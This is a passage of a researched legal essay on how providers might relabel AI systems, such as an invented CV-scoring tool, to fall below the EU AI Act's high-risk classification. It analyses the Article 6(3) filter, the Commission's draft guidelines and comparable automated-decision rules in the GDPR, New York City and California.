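# How AI systems are labelled to fall below regulatory and safety thresholds

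## What is relabelling, and when does it pay?

Relabelling an AI system means describing or presenting it so that it falls into a less regulated class, while what it does stays largely the same. The practice exists because most AI rules, whether in law or in a company's safety policy, apply mainly to systems above a threshold. That threshold may depend on what people use the system for, how much its output affects a decision, how much computation went into training it, or whether it has a dangerous ability. A company whose product is near a threshold has a reason to choose its description carefully.

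In an invented example, a software company trains a model that reads CVs and scores each job applicant from 0 to 100, and it sells the tool as "automated selection". A year later it sells the same tool as "preparatory support for recruiters". The model has not changed, and recruiters still see a ranked list with the same people at the bottom. Similar tools exist. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, describes a car-rental comparison site that asked applicants for a one-minute video. Software from the firm Retorio then turned each video into a personality and communication profile. appliedAI judged that system high-risk under the drafts of the EU's AI law.

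### Where the EU draws its line

That law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024 and assigns duties partly by role, with most falling on providers. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer who buys the tool is the deployer.

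That load depends on whether the system is high-risk, the Act's strictest class short of a ban. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, prepare technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the two routes into the class. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product-safety laws, or if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, such as employment. After a delay that lawmakers agreed in 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

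An AI system's risk classification depends on its use rather than its technology. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the question for the provider is what deployers will use the system for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. The same document-analysis software can be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing, according to *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's classification of 628 German AI startups. Much therefore depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for the system. Relabelling is possible because the provider writes that statement.

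The provider's freedom is limited because the legal definition of intended purpose, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers "promotional or sales materials and statements" as well as the instructions for use and the technical documentation. If a company writes "preparatory support" in the manual while its sales team promises automated selection, it has stated both purposes, and a regulator can hold it to either.

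The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems that the provider intends solely for "user assistance" or convenience fall outside the definition. Lawmakers made the change because the old definition risked covering too many harmless systems, but the new one makes classification depend more on the provider's own description.

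### Honest labels, avoision and misclassification

A low-risk label can be true. If the company removes the scoring and leaves a program that only converts CVs into a common format, "preparatory" is the right word. Providers can also redesign a product to reach a more lightly regulated class, which is often what a regulator would want. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of shift-planning software, which might be low-risk if it uses predicted customer flow but can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of employees. A vendor that drops the employee data changes what the software does, and the label changes as a result.

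Avoision is conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, somewhere between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The company could, for example, leave the scoring model unchanged, add a button that a recruiter must click to confirm each rejection, and argue that a human now makes the decision. If the recruiter clicks through 300 confirmations in an afternoon, the applicants are no better off, but the legal argument might still succeed.

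Unlawful misclassification means assigning a system a class that is wrong under the Act's own criteria. Article 6(3) is particularly relevant because it lets a provider declare a system in an Annex III area not high-risk if its task is narrow, preparatory or similar. The European Commission's *Article 80* page gives the procedure for checking these declarations. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider misclassified it. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance within a set period. Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses that deadline or misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements.

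Under Article 80, motive therefore matters only if the class is wrong. A company that wants to escape the duties does not violate the article if it finds a class that fits. If it gets the class wrong in good faith, it has a chance to fix the error, although an authority might still try to fine it for breaching a provider's ordinary duties. Nobody can yet say exactly where avoision ends and misclassification begins, because that depends on how courts read phrases they have not ruled on.

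### The ways around

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the most systematic account of these manoeuvres. In computer security, red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the paper applies this method to the text of the AI Act. It includes only strategies that comply with the letter of the law, go against its intent and make economic sense for the firm. It sorts them into three kinds, in which the firm stays outside the Act's scope, claims an exemption from all or part of it, or accepts that the Act applies and aims for a less strictly regulated category.

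Two of the scope strategies involve what they call veneers. The Act covers "machine-based" systems with some degree of autonomy, so a firm can add a person to the system and argue that the combination is neither fully machine-based nor autonomous. The rejection button in the example is a human veneer. Yew and colleagues object that people rely too heavily on machine advice (automation bias), so the veneer may not reduce the danger. They add that the Act's human-oversight requirements, which are meant to address this bias, would not apply to a system outside its scope.

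Pointing to a nominal human reviewer seems a weak argument that a tool falls outside the Act entirely. The Act's definition of an AI system lists "recommendations" as outputs, along with predictions and decisions, and refers to "varying levels of autonomy". An applicant score is still a recommendation even if a recruiter may ignore it. A provider has a better chance if it concedes that the tool is an AI system and uses the human reviewer to argue that it is not a high-risk one.

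In "reverse AI-washing", a firm wraps a model in conventional software and presents the result as not being AI. Ordinary AI-washing is the opposite, marketing human labour or simple rules as AI. The Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, leave room for the reverse kind because they exclude "simpler traditional software systems" from the definition of AI, along with systems whose rules come solely from people. Our scoring company could have its model grade every CV overnight and store the grades in a table. A sorting program with rules written by a programmer would then read the table and show recruiters a list, and the company would describe its product as the sorting program. Yew and colleagues sketch a similar design, in which AI generates data that an ordinary keyword search later retrieves, and point out that the model's risks pass downstream. A regulator could reasonably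 reply that a sorter using a model's grades doesn't run on human rules alone, but it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

The most obvious exemption to stretch is the one for systems that serve "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The company might call its first twenty customers research partners and the product a pilot study. Yew and colleagues cite legal scholarship that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. They compare Japan's use of a scientific exemption from whaling limits, under which its whalers killed about 330 whales a year. They also cite American patent cases in which several defendants unsuccessfully claimed an experimental-use exemption for work that earned revenue. An employer that rejects real people based on the scores would probably fail too, because research must be the system's "sole" purpose. The Act's exemption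 for open-source systems would not help the company either, because it does not cover high-risk systems.

A provider can get its product into a lighter category by leaving high-risk uses out of the stated purpose. Suppose a company markets its scorer as a general tool for ranking documents and never mentions hiring. An employer who then uses it to rank applicants changes the intended purpose, and under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer who makes a system high-risk in this way becomes its provider. The provider's duties move to the customer, who did not build the model and may not know that the duties have moved. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in data-protection law, where Microsoft answered calls to give students information about their data by arguing that the school was responsible. They also describe how a firm can present an education product as a general-purpose model with teaching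 as one use among many, and how a developer of large models can keep training just under a compute threshold.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was "little documentation of avoision in the wild" for the AI Act when they wrote, and they argue largely from precedents elsewhere. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Such precedents make it plausible that firms will work around a rule that is expensive to comply with. They don't show how many AI providers will do so, and authors who look for examples of loopholes will find the ones that worked. The lack of documented cases is not very informative either, since the high-risk duties do not apply until the end of 2027.

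A firm has no need to relabel its products if it can get wording that excludes them into the law. The paper's closest example to a live AI case is Workday, which sells recruiting software and was proposing policies that would cover an AI system only if it was a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. Yew and colleagues suggest that this wording could let Workday argue that its own products are not covered.

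### The arithmetic

A provider that wants to minimise cost faces a simple comparison. Let C be the compliance cost that it avoids by relabelling, R the cost of the relabelling itself, p the chance that an authority catches it, and F the penalty if that happens. Relabelling pays when

C > R + pF

or, after rearranging, when p is less than (C − R)/F. With C at 400,000 euros, R at 50,000 and F at 2 million, the break-even point is 350,000 divided by 2 million, or 17.5%. If the provider thinks its chance of being caught is lower than that, the relabelled product is cheaper on average.

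The values of R and F are illustrative. R would cover legal advice, new manuals and sales material, and perhaps the rejection button. It also includes some paperwork, because a provider that relies on the Article 6(3) filter must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendment shortened that registration, so R has probably fallen a little.

The sources for C give different figures. The 400,000 euros is the top of the range that Yew and colleagues report, and they also cite an estimate that the Act will add as much as 17% to development costs. The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes a lower estimate of 216,000 to 319,000 euros for one product in its first year at a company of 50 people. That estimate comes from research for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which predates the final text of the Act. In the July 2026 amendment,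 EU lawmakers wrote that late standards and late national preparations had made the burden "heavier than expected".

Under Article 99, in the amended version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page, a provider that fails in its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Yew and colleagues mention the more commonly quoted maximum of 35 million euros or 7% of global revenue, but that tier applies to banned practices such as social scoring. Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request carries a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two amounts, and since July 2026 this has also applied to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" in the two lesser tiers.

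Under that last rule, a small company with a turnover of 5 million euros can be fined at most 3% of it, or 150,000 euros, for breaching its high-risk duties. If C is 400,000 euros, the fine alone could not deter the company, even if detection were certain.

A provider who loses the argument must also bring the system into compliance, so it still pays C, only later. The realistic condition is therefore C > R + p(F + C), which lowers the break-even chance to (C − R)/(F + C). The table shows both versions, with R at 50,000 euros throughout.

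| C (euros) | F (euros) | Break-even chance, fine only | Break-even chance, fine plus later compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 2 million | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| 216,000 | 2 million | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| 400,000 | 15 million | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 400,000 | 150,000 | pays even if detection is certain | 63.6% |
| 400,000 | none | pays even if detection is certain | 87.5% |

The most worrying case is the bottom row, where the provider has a defensible story and the authority orders it to comply but does not fine it. Such a provider comes out ahead unless the authority catches it about seven times in eight. Avoision is therefore more attractive than crude misclassification, because a firm that keeps to the letter of the law avoids the fine F and, if caught, mostly just pays the compliance cost C later.

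Under Article 99, authorities setting a fine must consider intent and any financial benefit from the infringement, so a large saving on compliance can count against the provider. But a fine equal to the saving is not enough by itself to deter relabelling. If an authority catches one relabelled system in ten, the provider still keeps nine-tenths of the saving on average. The model also leaves out lost customers, damaged reputation and reluctance to break rules, so it overstates the appeal of relabelling.

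### Often the class is just unclear

Classification is hard, so a low-risk label isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid the rules. When appliedAI sorted 106 AI systems from ordinary company functions in 2023, it judged 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but could not classify the remaining 42, nearly 40% of the total. For software that allocates work, it was unclear what counts as a "task" and how allocating one differs from recommending one. For safety-critical functions, appliedAI could not tell whether a system was still a safety component if a backup would take over when it failed. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners apply the classification rules, also calls the process "far from straightforward".

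appliedAI based its 40% figure on drafts of the Act and, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* page, did not consider the Article 6(3) filter. In the newer startup study, which also left out the filter, the unclassifiable share was much smaller, at 69 of 628 companies. This does not show that the rules became clearer, since the newer study counted companies rather than systems, and many of its unresolved cases resulted from thin descriptions on company websites.

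The uncertainty also varied by department. In personnel departments, appliedAI found nine of ten systems high-risk and only one unclear. A vendor of applicant-scoring software in 2023 could have had little doubt that its product was high-risk. The real room for argument came with the filter, which let the vendor claim that its hiring tool was merely preparatory.

Doubt about how to classify a system can also push its label upward. appliedAI expected cautious companies to treat unclear systems as high-risk to stay out of trouble. But vendors had also told it that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk, which gives vendors a commercial reason to choose the lower-risk label, in addition to avoiding compliance costs.

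All this makes motive difficult to prove. A confused provider and one deliberately evading the rules can file the same declaration with the same reasoning, and the fine for circumvention depends on telling them apart. With the applicant scorer, an authority could at least point to the old brochure, which promised automated selection, and to the fact that the model had not changed since.

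## When does the EU AI Act accept that a system is only narrow or preparatory?

A vendor that calls its hiring software "preparatory" to avoid the high-risk duties has to satisfy the Article 6(3) filter. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four kinds of task that can qualify: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of a completed human activity, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment. The provider decides for itself whether its system fits and needs no one's approval before selling it.

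Article 6 gives no examples, so lawmakers told the European Commission to supply some by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Companies could comment until 23 July. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presents the text as a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from them.

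### Is the use on the list?

Classification starts with the use cases that Annex III lists within each of its areas, and only those use cases count. Software that books meeting rooms for a personnel department works in the employment area, but no listed use case covers it. Recruitment is a listed use, and the European Commission's overview of the Act includes CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

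A provider can try to stop the analysis here by presenting its product as a general tool, like the applicant scorer sold as a tool for ranking documents. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use.

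The Commission's draft therefore counts silence about a use against the provider. This reading is bold because the intended purpose is what the provider states, and the Act puts foreseeable misuse outside it. A provider could argue in court that it never specified a use it never mentioned. The Commission's reading serves the Act's aims better than that argument does, but it may be one of the easier parts of the draft to challenge.

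A clear and consistent exclusion does have legal value. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, Article 25 requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, explaining known failures and giving technical access. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that the system must not be made high-risk. Since the 2026 amendment, breaches of this duty can lead to fines, so vendors have another reason to state the exclusion.

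### Does it profile people?

Article 6(3) ends with a rule that a system in a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, however small its task. A provider should check this rule first, because a system that profiles people cannot be exempt as narrow or preparatory. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

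The European Commission distinguishes profiling from simple classification. A program that groups people by age, sex or height does not necessarily profile them, because profiling involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. A customs system that uses container numbers and routes to estimate which consignments break the rules does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

Profiling rules out the filter even when the person profiled is not the one the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find departures from its earlier hiring patterns. That might pass, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so the provider cannot use the filter.

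The applicant scorer profiles people because it processes CVs to judge how suitable each person is for a job. Whether the task is preparatory is therefore irrelevant, and renaming the product "preparatory support for recruiters" doesn't change its classification. The same applies to most tools that assess individual people in a listed use.

### The four conditions

A system that does no profiling has to meet only one of the four conditions. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

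| Task | What the provider must show | Could pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | The system changes the format, structure or category of data without judging its worth | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving a completed human activity | A person has finished the work, and the system refines the result without changing the outcome | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
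| Detecting decision patterns | The human assessment is complete, and the system only compares it with earlier ones | Checking officials' past eligibility decisions for inconsistencies | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | The work comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

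For procedural tasks, the hardest line to draw is between sorting and ranking. The European Commission describes a visa system that scans each file, converts it to text, puts the documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. The provider could use the filter as long as the system doesn't rank or hide documents, label any as less useful, or suggest what the officer should do next. An officer with sixty files to finish may well skip a document labelled "less useful", even though it can still be opened. The system can identify a passport from the document alone, but judging how useful it is depends on the decision the officer has to make.

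Search tools are hard to classify. The Act's recitals list searching and indexing as preparatory tasks, but most search engines rank their results by relevance, and the Commission doubts that a system which ranks input data is performing only a narrow procedural task. The provider of a search tool for caseworkers would do better to claim that the task is preparatory rather than narrow and procedural. It would still need to define "relevant" carefully, because a tool that puts the most incriminating page first, instead of just finding every page that mentions income, has begun to assess the case.

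A system that improves finished work may verify or polish what a person has done, but it may not produce a materially different result or alter anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. The Commission notes that lawmakers deliberately wrote "improve" rather than "review". A program that puts a recruiter's rejection letter into plainer language would be accepted, but one that takes a candidate off the recruiter's shortlist would not. A system may also flag errors, even though a person who sees the flag may then reverse the decision.

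The Commission allows providers more latitude with pattern detection. It accepts that the system's comparison may lead to a human review that replaces the original assessment. However, the original assessment must be complete, and the review must be "proper", meaning that the reviewer considers the evidence behind the original decision as well as the system's output. To support such a review, the system should not only flag a discrepancy but also give the reviewer information about it.

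Vendors of advisory software would most like to use the preparatory condition, but the Commission interprets it narrowly. A system can meet the condition while informing the person who makes the decision, provided its output is general, such as references to the law or to internal guidelines. If it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission regards its role as decisive. A benefits tool that displays the residence rules is therefore preparatory, but it would not meet the condition if it also indicated that a particular applicant does not satisfy those rules.

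Under the Commission's wording, the test depends on what the system produces, not on how often officials override its recommendations. An authority can apply it by looking at a few screens, whereas under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions it might have to collect months of decisions. The drawback is that the test also covers systems whose advice nobody follows.

### Can an exempt system still be risky?

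Under the general principle that opens Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission treats the four conditions that follow as exhaustive and requires no separate assessment of risk, although the principle could be read as requiring one. On the Commission's reading, a system that meets one of the conditions may be exempt even though some risks remain.

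In the same paragraph, however, the Commission writes that providers must interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the principle about material influence, which it has just dropped as a test.

The Commission accepts that detecting incomplete forms and sending them back to applicants could be a narrow procedural task. But a program that does this might wrongly report a missing certificate two days before the deadline, leaving the applicant unable to fix the problem in time. The error would in effect determine the outcome of the application. The program is still exempt if only the conditions matter, because checking for attachments is a narrow task, but the exemption looks doubtful if influence on the outcome matters too. The recitals describe an exempt system as one that has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision. This doesn't resolve the case, because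 the program affected the outcome before anyone considered the substance.

Pattern detection raises the opposite difficulty. If a system's comparison leads a reviewer to replace the original decision, the system has influenced the outcome in any ordinary sense, yet the provider can still use the filter. This must be because human review comes between the comparison and the new decision.

The most workable reading is that a system's influence on the decision helps determine what "narrow" and "preparatory" mean, but nobody weighs harm in general. Under this reading, a vendor can't keep a ranking tool out of the high-risk class by proving that it is accurate and fair. An authority also can't take the exemption away from a file converter merely because a data leak would hurt applicants. The form checker remains a hard case, and its provider would be wise to let applicants correct a false report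 after the deadline.

### Adding a person or splitting the system

The confirmation button from the earlier example, which a recruiter clicks to approve each rejection, does not take the system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The Act also requires human oversight for every high-risk system, so if oversight took a system out of the class, providers could avoid the other duties by meeting that one.

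Human involvement is still evidence of what the system's task is. If an official finishes an assessment before the software runs, that supports a claim that the software only improves completed work. A firm could make a real change to its product by requiring recruiters to record their own judgement before they see the software's output. For hiring tools this would rarely be enough, however, because software that evaluates a candidate is profiling them whether it runs before or after the recruiter's assessment.

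A company can also make a system look narrow by splitting it into modules. The scoring company could sell one module that converts CVs into a table, another that extracts years of experience and a third that orders the rows, and describe each as a small procedural tool. The Commission would assess the three together, because their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. Even a module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption as part of such a configuration. The same reasoning largely applies to the earlier design, in which a model grades CVs overnight and a conventional program sorts the grades in the morning.

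The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with some independence. One agent might collect applications, another summarise them and a third arrange interviews. If their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the agents count as one high-risk system.

A component can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into outputs that materially influence a case. A CV converter could therefore be exempt if recruiters read the converted files themselves, but not if it supplies the table that a ranking program uses. The answer is less clear when an employer buys the converter and the ranking program from different companies and connects them itself. The employer may then become the provider of the combined system under Article 25, but the Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on the details.

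### Three versions of the recruitment tool

Suppose the scoring company now offers three recruitment products. The first files each application under the job the applicant named, the second reports missing documents, and the third ranks the candidates. Because all three are for recruitment, it is safest to assume that each falls within Annex III and needs the filter to avoid being classed as high-risk.

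The filing tool probably counts as narrow or preparatory. It reads a job title or reference number and puts the application in the matching folder, much like the sorting of applications by grade in the Commission's school example. It uses personal data but doesn't evaluate anybody. It no longer counts if the company adds a feature that reads the CV and suggests a more suitable job. The output is still a folder name, but the system is now profiling applicants because it assesses what they can do.

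The document checker probably qualifies too, by analogy with the Commission's example of incomplete forms. It should check only whether a document is present, as in the procedural report "no degree certificate attached". Reporting "insufficient proof of leadership experience" would be an assessment. If the employer sets the tool to reject incomplete applications automatically, the provider will find it harder to argue that the tool has no material influence on the outcome.

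The ranking tool doesn't qualify for the exemption because it profiles applicants. Even without the profiling rule, it would meet none of the exemption's conditions, because it scores people rather than filing their papers, gives a specific evaluation of each one, and does so before any human assessment that it could improve or check. Having a recruiter review the list doesn't change this.

If the company sells all three as a single hiring package, the exemptions for the filing tool and the document checker are also at risk. The company would have to show that those functions are separable and don't feed the ranking. That might be hard for the filing tool, because a program that ranks candidates for each job needs information on who applied for which job.

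### The written assessment and the register

A provider that relies on the filter must write down its reasoning before the product goes on the market. The European Commission expects four things in this document:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system falls within Annex III
- which condition it meets, and why
- why it does not profile people

The provider keeps the documentation and gives it to an authority on request. Providers may not realise that writing it means admitting that the system has a use listed in Annex III. If the authority rejects the claim that the task is narrow, the provider has already conceded the rest of the case. A firm that argues instead that its product is outside Annex III altogether makes no such admission, and Article 6(4) doesn't require it to document or register anything.

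Under Article 49(2), the provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in the 2026 amendment. Lawmakers kept it, describing registration in the amending regulation as "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. But they deleted points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B, so providers no longer have to publish a short summary of their grounds for the exemption or list the member states where they offer the system.

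The stated reason for dropping the summary from the register was to reduce costs. The saving can't be large, because providers must still write the full reasoning for their own files and would only have had to condense it. The loss to outsiders is greater, because a rejected applicant, a journalist or a rival vendor could have read the summary and noticed that a "filing tool" was ranking people. They can still find out that a provider has claimed the exemption, but only the authorities can demand the explanation. Employers and other deployers, whom the Commission encourages to check the register before they buy, will also find less in it.

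If an authority opens the Article 80 procedure described earlier, the written assessment is likely to be the main evidence of whether the provider meant to circumvent the rules. If the assessment omits the ranking function but the product's sales brochure mentions it, the provider would have difficulty explaining the omission as an honest mistake.

### Safety components

The filter applies only to Annex III systems. A provider whose system is high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, can't avoid that classification by calling the system's task narrow or preparatory. The provider has to argue that the system is not a safety component, and the 2026 amendment changed how it can argue this.

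The narrower definition described earlier would by itself give vendors a reason to present their products as conveniences. The new Article 6(1a) also excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or quality control.

Under Article 6(1b) of the EU AI Act, a system that otherwise fits the exclusion still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. For example, a vendor might sell software that assigns passengers to lifts to shorten the queue. If it fails, people wait longer. But if the vendor adds control of how fast the doors close and calls the feature "passenger comfort", a malfunction could injure someone, so the software counts as a safety component despite the label.

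This safeguard is harder to avoid than anything in the Annex III filter, because it depends on what happens when the system fails, not on what the provider intended it to do. Vendors of tools that only inform a person can still argue that the danger comes from how the person reacts. The drafting also has a small gap, because the main definition covers danger to property as well as to people, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. It is therefore unclear how the Act treats an optimisation system whose failure could wreck equipment without hurting anybody.

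### The dates, and a way to need no label

Lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for Annex III systems, to December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

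The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 6, but not Section 5, which contains the registration duty. Read literally, the Act has required providers to register exempt systems since August 2026, although the article that creates the exemption does not apply until December 2027. In practice, the registration duty probably also starts in December 2027, since a provider can hardly rely on an exemption that does not yet apply.

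The transitional rule in Article 111 matters more. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified in 2026 that one lawfully sold unit extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first licence for the ranking tool in November 2027 could then keep selling the same design to new customers for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline.

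Such a company doesn't need to call its product preparatory, at least for a while. But software changes constantly, and each new version will raise the question of whether the change is "significant", so vendors will have a reason to label retraining a model as maintenance.

### Is the filter too generous or too strict?

A filter is easy to justify because Annex III covers whole activities, such as recruitment, that include many routine tasks. A small firm that faced the full compliance costs for a tool that detects duplicate applications would probably drop the product, without making applicants any safer.

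Arguably, the filter is also too strict for this job. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers anticipate. Critics who think the Act overregulates could fairly cite a small employer that interviews every applicant and uses software only to write a line about each one's strengths. The software profiles people, so it is high-risk, although nobody loses an interview because of it. The provider cannot avoid that classification by showing that the tool is harmless, because the conditions are exhaustive and the profiling rule has no threshold for harm.

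The opposite objection is that the company with the most to gain from an exemption also grants it. The Act's rules for the most powerful models have raised a similar worry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which The Future Society, other organisations and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves. Self-assessment is cheap and fast, and authorities could not examine every file converter in Europe before its release, but self-assessment works only if authorities examine some systems and providers expect them to.

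If the Commission keeps its draft largely as it is, the profiling rule, the ban on specific recommendations and the joint assessment of split systems will leave little room for a tool that evaluates people to qualify under the filter. The main weakness will then lie outside the filter's wording. A vendor set on avoiding the rules would do better to claim that its product has no listed use or to launch before December 2027. Neither route leaves an entry in the register for an authority to check.

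## When does a tool that only advises count as making the decision?

The Article 6(3) filter depends mainly on what kind of output a system produces. Several other laws on automated decisions about people use an influence test, based on how much the output affects the decision. A deployer that wants to stay outside such a law argues that a person makes the final decision. Whether that works depends on the law's wording, so the same score can count as advice under one law and as the decision under another.

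Under all the laws compared here, the company using the tool is the first to judge whether the law applies to it. A regulator or court considers the question later, if at all.

### "Solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that national law authorises. Read literally, this is the easiest test to escape, because it seems to be enough that an employee has the power to reject the system's output.

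Credit scoring showed how both a lender and a scoring agency could avoid rules on solely automated decisions. A bank could say that its loan officer made the decision, and the agency could say that it only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the data behind the score. OQ complained unsuccessfully to Hesse's data-protection authority and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself an automated decision.

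The Court first read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, here the probability that a person will repay. To count the score as a decision, it also had to establish that the score seriously affected OQ, and for that it relied on the German court's findings about how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, explains that the German court had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the scores and that a low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal.

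Once the score itself counts as the decision, the loan officer's role does not affect whether that decision was "solely" automated, because SCHUFA calculates the probability automatically before the officer gets involved. The Court therefore had to ask only how strongly the bank relied on the score, not whether the bank's review was genuine.

It also relied on the law's purpose. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to give anyone that information, and the bank usually could not, because it does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

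Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling requires the credit agency, not just the lender, to comply with Article 22. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. But OQ had not yet won. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring.

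The Court did not define "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants presumably meets the description, but one that refuses 70 may not. The ruling also makes the agency's legal position depend on its customers, since the same score could be an automated decision if the bank receiving it always follows it, but only a piece of information if the bank doesn't.

The vendor of the applicant scorer might likewise be the one making the decisions if it runs the model itself and employers nearly always reject the lowest-scoring applicants. Its contracts could require customers to treat the score as one factor among several. That clause would probably make little difference if rejection figures showed that customers were not doing so, since the SCHUFA test depends on what customers do. Getting those figures is the harder problem, because the employers hold them.

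### "Substantially assist or replace"

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The city's rules narrowed "substantially assist", which would otherwise seem to cover most scoring software. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight therefore falls outside the law.

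A tool's stated weight in a decision is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose an employer averages the software's score with an interview mark, each counting for half. The software's scores range from 0 to 100, while interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 75. For those applicants, the interview can change the average by at most 2.5 points, while the software can change it by up to 50. The software therefore determines almost the whole ranking, even though the employer's policy gives the two scores equal weight.

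The employer also applies this test itself, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides that the law doesn't cover its software. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, uses no such software, or uses it and has decided that it doesn't count. A regulator can't tell from the website either, and would have to ask for the hiring records.

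### "Substantially replace"

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's consumer privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the bar for counting as ADMT relatively high. A tool must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

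The drafters then defined human involvement, which makes the test harder to escape than it looks. The reviewer must

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

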